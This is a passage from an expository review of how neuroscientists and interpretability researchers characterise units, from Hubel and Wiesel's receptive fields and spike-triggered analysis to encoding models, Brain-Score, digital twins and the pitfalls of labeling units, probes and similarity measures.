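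Hubel and Wiesel's *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex* (1962) reports recordings from 303 cortical cells in forty anesthetized cats. They projected still and moving spots, slits, edges and dark bars onto a screen in front of the cats. They called 233 of the cells simple. A simple cell's receptive field had excitatory and inhibitory regions side by side with straight boundaries, so a typical cell responded best to a slit of light that covered its excitatory region. Turning the slit by five or ten degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. Hubel and Wiesel could usually use a map of the regions to predict, at least roughly, how a simple cell would respond to other shapes.

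That didn't work for the other 70 cells, which they called complex. Many of these did not respond to small spots at all, but responded to a bar or edge at one orientation almost anywhere in the field. Hubel and Wiesel had to find effective stimuli by trial and error, and warned that this could make a cell seem more or less complicated than it was.

Cells in the lateral geniculate body, which relay signals from the eye to the cortex, have round fields like the ones Kuffler found. Hubel and Wiesel proposed how the cortical fields could be built from these. If several geniculate cells with "on" centers along a line all excite the same cortical cell, that cell will have an elongated "on" region and respond to a slit. If several simple cells with the same orientation and slightly different positions all excite one complex cell, that cell will respond to an edge wherever the edge falls.

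Hubel and Wiesel called this scheme "obviously tentative" and pointed out that the responses would be the same if any excitatory connection were replaced by an inhibitory one from a geniculate cell of the opposite type. Light that makes an "on" cell excite the cortical cell more would make an "off" cell inhibit it less, with the same effect. The recordings could not distinguish the two arrangements, and Hubel and Wiesel saw no reason why both should not occur.

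Better evidence for the wiring came more than thirty years later. In 1995 Clay Reid and José-Manuel Alonso recorded from geniculate and cortical cells at the same time. They looked for pairs in which a spike in the geniculate cell was followed, after a short fixed delay, by extra spikes in the cortical cell, which indicates a direct connection. They found these connections mainly where the geniculate cell's center lay over a region of the same type in the simple cell's field, as the scheme requires. In 1996 David Ferster and colleagues cooled the cortex to quiet its own circuits and found that the signals still reaching simple cells from the geniculate were tuned to orientation. The second stage is less certain, because some complex cells receive geniculate signals directly.

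### Random stimuli and the spike-triggered average

Experimenters who choose their stimuli can miss a cell's response to stimuli they didn't think to try. Reverse correlation avoids this by presenting random stimuli and working backwards from the cell's spikes to the stimuli that came before them. *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses* (Chichilnisky, 2001) explains the procedure for cells in the visual system.

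The animal, or a piece of its retina in a dish, views a flickering checkerboard. On every frame, the brightness of each square is drawn at random. The stimulus at any moment is then a list of numbers, s, which gives the brightness of every square over the last fraction of a second, measured from the average. The lists are long. A display of 256 squares in three colors, with 15 frames of history, needs 11,520 numbers. Each time the cell fires, the experimenter saves the list for the moment just before. The mean of the saved lists is the spike-triggered average:

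STA = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N)/N

where N is the number of spikes. If a square tended to be bright before spikes, it comes out bright in the average. If it made no difference, it comes out gray. For one ganglion cell from a macaque monkey, Chichilnisky's average showed a bright patch with a faint dark ring around it, which is Kuffler's center and surround. It faded to gray about 200 milliseconds before the spike, so light from earlier than that had no measurable effect.

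To say what the average measures, one needs a model of the cell. The usual choice is the linear-nonlinear model:

r = f(k·s)

This has the same form as the artificial unit described earlier. The filter k holds the weights, k·s is the weighted sum of the numbers in the stimulus, and r is the firing rate. The function f can include a threshold or a maximum firing rate.

Under the right conditions, the average points in the direction of k, which can be shown by pairing each stimulus with its mirror image across the line through k. Suppose the stimulus has two pixels and k = (2, 1). The stimulus (1, 0) gives k·s = 2. Its mirror image, (0.6, 0.8), also gives 2, so the cell responds equally to both. The two stimuli also have the same length, meaning their squared pixel values have the same sum. If stimuli of the same length are equally likely, these two contribute equally to the average. Their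 sum is (1.6, 0.8), or 0.8 times k. Every other stimulus can be paired with its mirror image too, so the average lies along k.

Once k is known, the experimenter can easily estimate f by grouping the moments with similar values of k·s and finding the mean number of spikes in each group. The scale of k stays unknown, as with the rescaled relu units.

The argument makes three assumptions. The first is that the cell follows the model, with a single filter. The second is that stimuli of equal length are equally likely, which is true if the experimenter draws each number independently from the same bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). The third is that the stimuli that precede spikes differ on average from the rest, since otherwise their average is zero.

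The average can be wrong when the second assumption fails. If k is still (2, 1), but each pixel can only be +1 or −1 and the cell fires whenever k·s exceeds 2, then only (1, 1) makes the cell fire. The average is therefore (1, 1), which wrongly gives the two pixels equal weight. Samengo and Gollisch (2012), in *Spike-triggered covariance*, note that more data does not remove this kind of error. The error matters in practice because natural images are full of correlations and far from meeting the assumption. Correcting for the correlations between pixels helps, but doesn't in general make the average reliable.

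### A cell that the average misses

The third assumption can fail completely. Suppose a cell receives light from two pixels, each +1 or −1 at random, and fires only when they are equal.

| First pixel | Second pixel | Does the cell fire? | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | Yes | +2 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | No | 0 | +2 |
| −1 | +1 | No | 0 | −2 |
| −1 | −1 | Yes | −2 | 0 |

The stimuli that precede spikes are (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), in equal numbers, so the spike-triggered average is (0, 0). An experimenter who relied only on this average would conclude that the cell ignores both pixels, although they determine its firing completely.

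The spike-triggered covariance measures how the stimuli before spikes are spread around their average:

C = average of (s − STA)(s − STA)ᵀ

It is a table with one row and one column per pixel. Entries on the diagonal give each pixel's variance, and the others show how pixels vary together. Here they are:

| | Variance of each pixel | Covariance of the two pixels |
|---|---|---|
| All stimuli | 1 | 0 |
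| Stimuli before spikes | 1 | 1 |

The covariance has risen from 0 to 1, so the pixels matter jointly. The directions in which the spread has changed the most (the eigenvectors of C) show how. Here they are the sum of the pixels and their difference. Both have a variance of 2 over all four stimuli, but among the stimuli that precede spikes, the sum has a variance of 4 and the difference has a variance of 0. Plotting the firing against the difference then shows that the cell fires at 0 and is silent at +2 and −2.

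So the cell does fit the linear-nonlinear model, with k = (1, −1) and an f that peaks at zero. It also fits the model with k = (1, 1) and an f that is high at both ends. The four stimuli can't distinguish these two descriptions, but a plain gray stimulus, (0, 0), could, because the first description predicts that the cell will fire and the second predicts that it won't.

Simoncelli, Paninski and colleagues (2004), in *Characterization of Neural Responses with Stochastic Stimuli*, warn that the covariance method is guaranteed to work only for Gaussian stimuli, and these pixels are not Gaussian. Samengo and Gollisch later extended the method to any distribution in which stimuli of equal length are equally likely. Suppose the pixels are Gaussian and a similar cell fires when both are brighter than average or both are darker than average. The stimuli that make it fire still average zero, but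 the variance of the pixels' sum rises from 2 to about 3.3 and the variance of their difference falls from 2 to about 0.7.

Complex cells present the same difficulty. In a standard model, the cell applies two filters to the image, squares the results and adds them. Reversing light and dark changes neither square, so the average is zero. The covariance method recovers two directions, and Simoncelli and colleagues report that experimenters have found such pairs in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. But the method finds only the plane containing the two filters. If the filters are at right angles and equally strong, turning both by the same angle within the plane leaves the sum of squares unchanged, so an experimenter could not tell from the cell's responses to any set of images which pair it uses.

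The covariance can also fail when a cell's response depends on three pixels. If a cell fires when an even number of the three are dark, then before spikes each pixel is bright half the time and any two match half the time, just as in the full set of stimuli. Detecting the pattern requires analyzing the pixels three at a time, and each additional pixel analyzed jointly requires far more data.

### Predictions for natural images

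In *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?*, Bruno Olshausen and David Field (2005) assessed what half a century of such work had achieved in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. They estimated that physiologists had characterized about 40 percent of the kinds of cells there, and that existing models explained 30 to 40 percent of the variance in those cells' responses. Multiplying the two gives 12 to 16 percent, so they concluded that about 85 percent of V1's function was still unexplained. The 40 percent figure is a rough judgment that reflects their concern that electrodes tend to pick up large and active cells, and that experimenters pass over cells that do not respond to their stimuli.

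In the same year, Matteo Carandini and colleagues wrote in *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* that knowing would mean being able to predict responses to arbitrary stimuli, including natural ones. They thought models built on linear filters might do this, provided the models also adjusted a cell's responsiveness to the surrounding image and to earlier stimuli.

Deep networks have since improved the predictions considerably. Santiago Cadena and colleagues (2019) recorded from V1 in macaques viewing natural images, and predicted the responses from the activations of a network trained to recognize objects. They explained about half of the variance that remained after excluding variation between repeats of the same image, while a linear-nonlinear model with a single filter explained about 16 percent. Part of the old shortfall therefore came from the models, since a richer set of features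 predicted the same responses better.

Edgar Walker and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to predict the responses of thousands of cells in mouse V1, used it to compute the image that should excite each cell most, and showed those images to the same mice. The images excited the cells more than control stimuli did. Many contained complicated patterns quite unlike the striped patches that textbooks describe as the best stimulus for V1 cells.

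### Where a unit's output goes

Even a perfect prediction of a cell's responses would not show what the rest of the brain does with them. Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski demonstrated this problem in 1988 with a small artificial network, which they trained to estimate how strongly a smoothly shaded surface was curved, and in which direction. The network had 122 input units with round receptive fields like those in the retina. These units fed 27 intermediate units, which fed 24 output units.

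After training, they mapped the receptive fields of the intermediate units as a physiologist would. Many had elongated "on" and "off" regions side by side, like the cells physiologists called edge or bar detectors. But the network's task was to measure the curvature of surfaces, not to find edges or bars.

A unit that covers three neighboring pixels shows how this is possible. Suppose its activation is relu(2 × middle − left − right).

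| Stimulus | Left, middle, right | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Even light | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Steady gradient | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0 |
| Bright bar | 0, 1, 0 | 2 |
| Rounded column lit from the front | 0.8, 1, 0.8 | 0.4 |

The unit responds most strongly to a bar, but it also measures how sharply the shading gradient changes, which is a clue to the curvature of a rounded surface. Anyone who tested it with bars would call it a bar detector, but its function in the network depends on which units receive its output. With the same receptive field, it could help some units estimate curvature or help others find the strokes in printed letters.

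Lehky and Sejnowski named the pattern of a unit's outgoing connections its projective field, and argued that one needs to know both the receptive field and the projective field to say what a unit does. Their result shows that receptive fields like those Hubel and Wiesel found are compatible with measuring curvature, a purpose that no one had considered. It does not show that edge detectors in the cortex actually measure curvature.

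### Sound in the owl and motion in the fly

In two well-known cases, researchers did get from single cells to a mechanism, and in both they needed more than maps of responses.

A sound from the right reaches the right ear slightly before the left. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed that the brain measures this time difference with a row of cells, each of which fires most when signals from the two ears reach it at the same time. The nerve fibers that carry those signals differ in length. If the sound arrives 100 microseconds earlier on the right, the signals coincide at the cell whose path from the right ear takes 100 microseconds longer than its path from the left. The most active cell therefore indicates where the sound came from.

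Barn owls can hunt in the dark by ear. In 1978 Eric Knudsen and Masakazu Konishi found cells in the owl's midbrain that each responded to sound from one direction and were arranged as a map of space. This showed what the brain had computed, but not how. Catherine Carr and Konishi later traced the fibers at an earlier stage of processing, where fibers from the two ears enter from opposite sides. They found that spikes arrived later the farther they traveled along the fibers, as Jeffress's scheme requires. Konishi's group also injected a local anesthetic into the pathway that carries timing. This changed how cells later in the pathway responded to time differences between the ears, but not how they responded to loudness differences, which are carried by a separate pathway.

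Mammals seem to solve the same problem differently. David McAlpine and colleagues reported in 2001 that many cells in guinea pigs fire most at time differences longer than the animal's head can produce. The peak of such a cell's tuning curve can't mark the direction of a real sound, but the cell's firing changes steeply over the range of differences that do occur. The brain could find the direction by comparing the total activity of two large groups of cells, one on each side. In 2002 Antje Brand and colleagues blocked inhibition in gerbils with a drug, and the peaks moved to near zero, which suggests that precisely timed inhibition helps set the peaks, not just fiber length. Researchers still dispute the details in mammals. In both kinds of animal, a single cell's firing rises and falls with the time difference, so you couldn't tell from one tuning curve which method the brain was using.

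The study of motion detection in insects began with behavior. Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt (1956) watched beetles turn in response to moving patterns and proposed a circuit with two light sensors, A and B. The circuit delays A's signal and multiplies it by B's, does the same with the roles reversed, and subtracts the second product from the first. Suppose the delay is one step, and a spot of light passes A at step 1 and B at step 2. A's delayed signal arrives with B's, so the first product is 1, the second is 0, and the output is +1. If the spot moves the other way, the output is −1. Reverse correlation could easily miss such a multiplier, because when the two inputs are each +1 or −1, their product is +1 exactly when they are equal.

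Horace Barlow and William Levick proposed a different circuit in 1965, after recording from rabbit retinas, in which motion in the wrong direction triggers inhibition that cancels the response. A cell with either circuit would fire for motion in one direction and stay quiet for the other.

Work on fruit flies combined several kinds of evidence. Matthew Maisak and colleagues (2013) found that each cell of two types, T4 and T5, responds to motion in one of four directions. T4 cells respond to bright edges and T5 cells to dark ones. Silencing both types removed the motion responses of the large cells that they feed. Wiring diagrams made with electron microscopes showed that T4 cells receive signals from neighboring points in the fly's view through several other types of cell. Jürgen Haag and colleagues (2016) then stimulated neighboring points one after another and found that T4 cells both amplify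 signals that arrive in the right order and suppress those that arrive in the wrong order, so each of the older proposals was partly right. In 2022 Lukas Groschner and colleagues reported how a single T4 cell can multiply its input signals. Excitation from one point has much more effect if it arrives just as inhibition from another is lifting.

### Labeling artificial units by their strongest inputs

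Researchers who study artificial networks map receptive fields in much the same way. They run many images or texts through the network, pick out the few that activate a unit most, and name the unit after what those inputs have in common. They can also compute an artificial image that excites the unit as strongly as possible, a method called feature visualization. Hubel and Wiesel's worry about trial and error is smaller here because a computer can try millions of inputs. But the highest activations are only a small part of what a unit does.

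Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how much a unit's label can depend on the texts used to choose it. They searched several sets of text for the sentences that most activated a given unit in BERT, an early language model. The top sentences within one set often shared an obvious theme, but the same unit's top sentences in another set shared a different one.

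In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the labeling. They had the language model GPT-4 label each of the 307,200 neurons in a smaller model, GPT-2 XL, based on texts that activated it. GPT-4 then used only the label to predict the neuron's activations on other text. Just over 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. Jing Huang and colleagues (2023) tested some of the highest-scoring labels more strictly, by checking whether a neuron was active for all the inputs that fitted its label and for no others. They found high error rates, and when they intervened on the neurons, they found little or no evidence that the model used them for the concepts in their labels.

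Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2024) built image networks whose units produce whatever feature visualization the designer chooses, while responding to quite different things in ordinary photographs. A network's designer could therefore mislead an auditor who relied on feature visualizations.

A good label for a unit may be little help in judging how important the unit is. Hu and colleagues cite evidence from image networks that a unit's selectivity is sometimes a poor guide to how much the network depends on it. But they also cite cases where manipulating units with a recognizable meaning changed the network's behavior.

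Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) examined Lehky and Sejnowski's point in language models. They compared labels based on the inputs that activate a feature with labels based on the words that become more likely when a researcher turns the feature up. Input-based labels often failed to describe the feature's effect on the model's output. Output-based labels described that effect better, and combining the two gave the best results overall.

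## Models that predict or decode recorded activity

Spike-triggered methods fit a model with one or two filters to one cell at a time. Neuroscientists now also fit models with millions of weights, and some of these models predict the activity of thousands of cells at once. An encoding model predicts recorded activity from the stimulus or from features computed from it. A decoding model predicts a variable, such as which object an animal is looking at, from the recorded activity. People who study artificial networks usually call a decoding model a probe.

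### How to fit an encoding model

*Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex* describes two approaches. In the data-driven approach, researchers train a whole network on pairs of stimuli and recorded responses. In the task-driven approach, they start with a network already trained on another task, usually naming the objects in photographs, and fit only a mapping from its activations to the recorded responses.

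That link is usually a weighted sum. Suppose an animal and a network have both received the same images. The network's activations go into a table X, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, and one cell's responses go into a list y. Ridge regression chooses the weights β that make this quantity as small as possible:

‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖²

The first term is the total squared error of the predictions, Xβ. The second is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. Suppose the network has a single unit, with activations of 1 and 2 on two images, and the cell fires 2 and 4 spikes. When λ is zero, the best weight is 2, which fits exactly. Raising λ to 5 shrinks the best weight to 1.

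The penalty makes the fit worse on these two images, but researchers need it because a network often has more units than there are images. Without the penalty, the fitted weights can then reproduce every response exactly, including chance variation, and such weights usually predict responses to new images badly. Researchers therefore choose λ by trying several values on part of the data, and they test the result on images left out of the fitting. The usual score is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they have no linear relation.

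### A perfect score from a different computation

A hypothetical simple brain receives two numbers, the loudness of a sound at each ear. One cell fires at a rate equal to the larger number and another at a rate equal to the smaller. A candidate network receives the same two numbers, but one of its units computes their sum and the other their absolute difference.

| Loudness at the two ears | Network: sum | Network: gap | Brain: larger | Brain: smaller |
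|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 and 2 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 and 4 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The larger number always equals half the sum plus half the gap, and the smaller always equals half the sum minus half the gap. Regression with a negligible penalty would find these weights and predict both cells perfectly for every new sound, even though the brain sorts its inputs and never adds them. Predicting the network from the brain wouldn't reveal the difference either, because adding the two cells' rates gives the sum and subtracting them gives the gap. The two descriptions differ by a change of basis, like the linear systems whose outputs are the same for every choice of T.

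Damage would reveal the difference. If the "larger" cell died, the brain would still have the loudness at the quieter ear, whereas the network without its "sum" unit would have only the gap between the two numbers, which is the same for 3 and 5 as for 93 and 95.

### Decodable information and used information

A network that detects dogs in pictures can illustrate a different weakness of decoding. Its first unit adds 1 for a dog and 1 for an outdoor setting. Its second unit is 1 for an outdoor setting, and the output is the first unit minus the second.

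| Picture | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, indoors | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog, outdoors | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| No dog, indoors | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No dog, outdoors | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A probe on the second unit can classify pictures as indoor or outdoor with perfect accuracy, although the setting doesn't affect the network's output. An intervention can confirm this. Adding 1 to both units for an indoor picture makes the probe classify it as outdoor, but the network's answer about the dog stays the same.

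The experimenter has to intervene carefully, though, because changing one unit can change more than one piece of information. For a picture of a dog indoors, adding 1 to the second unit alone makes both activations 1, as they are for an outdoor picture with no dog. This changes the information about the dog as well as the setting. The output changes from 1 to 0, which could be mistaken for proof that the network relies on the setting to find dogs.

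Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, count a pattern of activity as a representation of something only if an observer can reliably decode that thing from it and changing the pattern changes the system's behavior in the expected way. The setting in the dog detector meets only the first condition. The activity that a deception probe reads in a language model must meet both for the probe's readings to explain what the model does.

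### Predicting the primate visual cortex

Primates recognize objects using a chain of cortical areas called the ventral stream, which runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Some IT cells respond to things as complicated as faces, and for decades physiologists had no model that predicted these cells' responses well from the image. In 2014, Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues compared many artificial networks and found that the better a network was at recognizing objects, the better its activations predicted IT responses. Their best network, trained only to recognize objects, explained about half of the variance in IT responses that wasn't due to noise, much more than earlier models had. Its last layer predicted IT best, and the layer before that predicted V4 best.

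Other studies have found a similar correspondence between the order of the layers and the order of the areas. In *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved*, the earlier layers of an object-recognition network predict V4 better, and the later layers predict IT better. The correspondence partly depends on what the network has learned. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* reports that V4 usually matches a higher layer than V1 does, but that both areas match the same layer in an untrained network and in networks trained on certain tasks, such as jigsaw puzzles.

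Martin Schrimpf and colleagues turned such comparisons into a public benchmark, Brain-Score, in 2018. For V4 and IT, it uses 2,560 images and recordings from 88 electrodes in V4 and 168 in IT. For V1 and V2, it uses 315 texture images and recordings from about a hundred cells in each area. It fits the regression on 90 percent of the images and tests how well it predicts responses to the rest. A behavioral test measures whether a network confuses the same objects as primates do.

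Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks to find out whether larger networks and more data would raise these scores. They fitted a curve to each kind of score, where C is the amount of computing used in training and 1 is the highest possible score:

match with behavior = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

match with recordings = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

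According to the first curve, ten times as much computing closes about 13 percent of the remaining gap between networks and primates, so halving the gap takes about 100,000 times as much. According to the second curve, no amount of computing raises the match with the recordings above 0.48. If both curves hold far beyond the data, networks will eventually make the same confusions as primates, but their activations will still be a mediocre match for the recordings. Gokce and Schrimpf conclude that scaling up today's networks won't produce better models of the ventral stream.

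They also found that quite different architectures reached similar scores once they had enough training data. Some families of networks matched the recordings fairly well even before training, with random weights. Part of the score therefore comes from the network's architecture and the flexibility of the regression rather than from what the network learned.

### Digital twins of the mouse visual cortex

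A digital twin models particular recorded cells so that researchers can experiment on the model in place of the animal. To build data-driven twins for *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice. They trained the central part of a network, the core, on more than 900 minutes of eight of the mice's responses to natural videos. To make a twin of a new mouse, they kept the core fixed and fitted the mouse-specific parts of the network. These parts account for where the mouse is looking, how wide its pupils are and how fast it is running. They also give each neuron a position in the visual field and 512 weights on the core's features.

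Wang and colleagues divide the usual correlation by an estimate of what a perfect model could reach, given how much a neuron's responses vary between repeats of the same video. If that limit is 0.8 and the model reaches 0.6, the normalized score is 0.75. On new natural videos, twins with less than 30 minutes of data from their own mouse had a median normalized score above 0.65, while models trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour of data to reach that level.

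New kinds of stimuli are a harder test, and earlier models trained on natural videos had done poorly with artificial patterns. Wang and colleagues tested their twins on still photographs, drifting striped patches, flashing dots, moving noise and fields of moving dots, none of which were in the training data. With 16 minutes of recordings from the new mouse watching natural video, the twins had a median score above 0.55 on the striped patches. Single-mouse models needed more than an hour of recordings to reach that level. The twins also reproduced the neurons' tuning. Among the 11 percent of neurons with the strongest orientation tuning in the twin, the twin's preferred orientation typically differed from the real neuron's by 4 degrees.

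The 512 weights also contained some information about anatomy. A classifier given only a neuron's weights identified its type, out of 11 types of excitatory cell, 32 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent by chance. In a companion study, the weights helped predict which neurons were connected by synapses, beyond what the closeness of their fibers could explain. What a neuron responds to is evidently related to its type and connections, and a twin summarizes those responses efficiently. But the connections inside the twin do not correspond to synapses in the mouse.

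Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, examined the units inside this model much as a physiologist would, using drifting gratings and flowing patterns. They found that units in the recurrent part of the core most resembled V1. The feed-forward layers before it contained a group of units that stayed strongly active whatever the stimulus, unlike any cells in the mouse's retina. In the readout stage, which links the core to individual neurons, units fell into tight clusters with nearly identical responses, whereas responses in the mouse's V1 vary smoothly from cell to cell. The model predicts real neurons' responses well by adding up many of these artificial ones. Bertram and colleagues therefore call it a "partial digital twin", though they tested only one model with a limited set of stimuli.

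Two twins can also predict activity about equally well but differ internally. Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, trained eight twins on the same recordings from three freely moving mice, changing only the part that processes the image. The predictions of two twins had almost the same correlation with held-out recordings, 0.527 and 0.533. Lima and colleagues then tried to decode which of eight orientations a grating had from each twin's image-processing stage, and were right 78 percent of the time for one twin and 61 percent for the other. The lower figure varied by about nine points between training runs, so the true difference could be smaller. Across all eight twins, orientation tended to be decoded more accurately from those that predicted better (r = 0.79). Prediction accuracy is therefore only a rough guide to what information a twin contains,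 and decoding that information doesn't show whether the twin uses it.

### Known networks in place of the brain

Many researchers go further and infer how the brain works from which network best predicts its activity. In 2019 Kohitij Kar and colleagues argued that object recognition depends on recurrent connections in the ventral stream, partly because recurrent networks predicted the recordings better. *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction* (2026) argues that visual cortex is organized around predicting its next input, and cites as evidence the good match between the cortex and a recurrent network trained to make such predictions.

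Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, asked whether this kind of inference can be trusted. They first scored networks with very different designs against the macaque recordings in Brain-Score. The standard deviation of the scores was only 0.021 in V2, 0.023 in V4 and 0.016 in IT. In V1, however, networks with known properties of V1 cells built into them scored clearly better than the rest.

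Such similar scores could mean that the networks are about equally good models of the cortex, or that the method can't distinguish them. To find out, Han and colleagues replaced the brain with an artificial network whose architecture they knew, and checked whether the best-scoring of six candidates had the same architecture.

| Candidate | How it combines information from different parts of an image |
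|---|---|
| AlexNet, VGG11, ResNet18 | Convolution, which applies the same small filters all over the image, in feed-forward layers |
| CORnet-S | Convolution with recurrent connections |
| ViT-B/32 | Attention, which computes from the image itself how much each patch should affect the others |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | Learned weights between patches, which are the same for every image |

They showed the target and candidate networks the same 3,200 images of computer-generated objects and sampled 3,000 units from each layer of the target. They then used ridge regression to predict each sampled unit's activity from each layer of each candidate. A candidate's score was the median correlation at its best layer. The correct candidate had the same architecture and training data as the target but different random starting weights.

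This problem was much easier than a neuroscientist's. The target's activations contained no noise, and the correct architecture was always among the candidates. The sample of units was also large. Han and colleagues estimate that sampling each layer as sparsely as electrodes sample the primate visual cortex would have given them between 1 and 200 units.

The correct architecture had the highest score for most layers of the targets, but a wrong one scored highest for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. CORnet-S scored highest for some layers of ResNet18, so an investigator who relied on the scores would have concluded that a purely feed-forward network had recurrent connections. For other layers, the correct architecture scored highest, but the difference from some alternatives was not statistically significant.

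Han and colleagues then repeated the test with another widely used measure, centered kernel alignment, or CKA. If X and Y are tables of the candidate's and the target's activations, with every column shifted to average zero, then:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

CKA is stricter than regression because it doesn't let the investigator rescale each feature separately. Suppose a candidate has two uncorrelated units with equal variance, and the target has the same two units with the first multiplied by ten. Regression can undo the multiplication and predict the target perfectly, but CKA is only 0.71. Han and colleagues found that the correct architecture had the highest CKA score for every target, though some wrong architectures scored almost as high. When they included all the target's units instead of 3,000 per layer, the correct architecture scored clearly higher than the others.

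The choice of images mattered as well. Han and colleagues measured how well a set of images separates the right architecture from the wrong ones with an index:

(score of the right architecture − average score of the wrong ones) / (their sum)

Photographs and computer-generated objects had a higher index than images of texture and noise, even in the early layers of the targets. But Brain-Score uses texture and noise images for V1 and V2. Freeman and colleagues designed those images to study how V2 differs from V1, so the images may not suit comparing models in general.

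Most neuroscientists don't hope for an exact architectural match and would be content to learn, say, whether the cortex does anything like attention. So Han and colleagues left the correct architecture out and compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 that use attention, on three targets. The scores of the two groups overlapped widely. When the target was a ResNet34, which is convolutional, the groups did not differ significantly in six layers under regression and in seven under CKA. An investigator who compared only a few networks could therefore get the right or wrong answer depending on which ones they chose.

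They also noticed that AlexNet predicted the macaque's brain activity about as well as it predicted another AlexNet, or slightly better. The comparison is rough, since cortical cells and AlexNet's units may not be equally hard to predict. But it makes Gokce and Schrimpf's plateau at 0.48 harder to interpret. The plateau may mean that today's networks are poor models of the cortex, or it may partly reflect a limit of the scoring method that would cap even a correct model's score.

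In *Dynamics Based Neural Encoding with Inter-Intra Region Connectivity*, Gamal, Ehab and colleagues (2024) had more success with a different question, whether a target network processes still images or video. They compared more than 35 networks with four known targets. For both the image and the video transformer, which are networks built around attention, the correct family (image or video) scored higher. For the convolutional video network, the correct family scored significantly higher except in the early layers, and for the convolutional image network it did so in only three layers.

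Gamal and colleagues then applied the comparison to brain scans of people watching short clips. The video networks predicted activity in most visual areas better than the image networks did. The researchers suggest this is because the cortex encodes motion and change somewhat as the video networks do. Their trial on known networks makes this inference more credible than a ranking alone would. However, most of the image networks were trained on photographs and most of the video networks on clips of human actions, so the training data may explain some of the advantage.

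Han and colleagues recommend checking a proposed architecture directly against anatomy and designing stimuli for which rival architectures predict different responses. For example, a cell that combines only nearby parts of an image shouldn't respond differently when two distant parts change together, whereas a cell with inputs from the whole image might.

### Important features with little variance

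Regression scores and CKA depend on variance, so a feature that accounts for little of the activity has little effect on them, even if the network's output depends on it. Lampinen and colleagues trained a small feed-forward network to output two features of its input, one easy (such as whether a particular input is on) and one hard (such as whether an odd number of several inputs are on). The network learned to output both without errors on new inputs. The output depended equally on both features in the last layer before it, yet the easy feature explained more than 50 percent of the variance in that layer and the hard one only about 5 percent.

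Principal component analysis, a standard way to summarize recordings, finds the directions in which activity varies most. When Lampinen and colleagues applied it to this layer, the first few directions separated the inputs clearly by the easy feature but barely by the hard one. Even the single units that carried information about the hard feature usually varied more with the easy one, so a physiologist would probably have labeled them as easy-feature units.

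Similarity analysis can be just as misleading. Suppose a network represents the easy feature along one direction of its activity and the hard feature along another, uncorrelated direction with a tenth of the variance. Its CKA is 0.995 with a network that represents only the easy feature and 0.10 with one that represents only the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks with representational similarity analysis, which checks whether pairs of inputs with similar activity in one system also have similar activity in the other. Networks that computed both features looked very much like networks that computed only the easy one. In some cases, networks trained on the same hard task looked less like each other than like networks trained on an easy task.

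Easy features take up more of the variance than hard ones partly because networks tend to learn them first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the difference shrank but didn't disappear.

Another cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, as the two circuits for exclusive-or show. The intermediate wires have the same values for inputs 01 and 10 in the "not both" circuit, and for 00 and 11 in the "one alone" circuit. Each circuit discards a distinction that the other keeps, so the intermediate wires in one don't fully determine those in the other. If all four inputs are equally common, the best prediction of any intermediate wire in one circuit from those in the other explains only a third of its variance, even without noise.

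This is a problem for neuroscientists who estimate the best score a model could get by measuring how well one animal's activity predicts another's. They usually treat whatever activity this doesn't predict as noise or individual quirks. If two animals computed exclusive-or with different circuits, a model could reach the estimated best score and still miss most of how either animal computes it.

Encryption shows that a system can compute with values that nobody can decode from its internal representations. Suppose someone wants a machine to add 3 and 4 without revealing either number to it. They add a secret random digit to each and keep only the last digit of each result. If the secret digits are 9 and 5, then 3 becomes 2 and 4 becomes 9. The machine adds 2 and 9 and keeps the last digit, 1. The person then subtracts both secret digits from 1, adding 10 whenever the result is negative, and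 gets 7. With new random digits for every sum, nobody could decode the 3, the 4 or the 7 from inside the machine, however many sums they recorded. Homomorphic encryption extends this idea to arbitrary computations. It is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues think the need for efficiency may be one reason brains and trained networks use formats that are easier to read.

They remain fairly positive about analyzing representations. The easy feature does influence the network's output, and two networks that look alike because of it do share part of their computation. But the method may not give a complete account, and researchers may concentrate on strong signals because those are easy to find. The same bias may help explain why such different architectures have similar brain scores, if they all share the easy features. A more optimistic explanation is that the similarity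 comes from constraints on how any system can learn to see.

Interventions help only partly, because researchers usually pick their targets with the same biased tools. A strong intervention on one feature can also overwhelm the contribution of others and make it seem like the only cause. Lampinen and colleagues recommend first describing the system's behavior as fully as possible. In their small network, that would have immediately shown that the easy feature can't account for half of the output. Such a description is much harder to produce for an animal, or for a language model that can answer almost any question.

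### Prediction and control as goals in themselves

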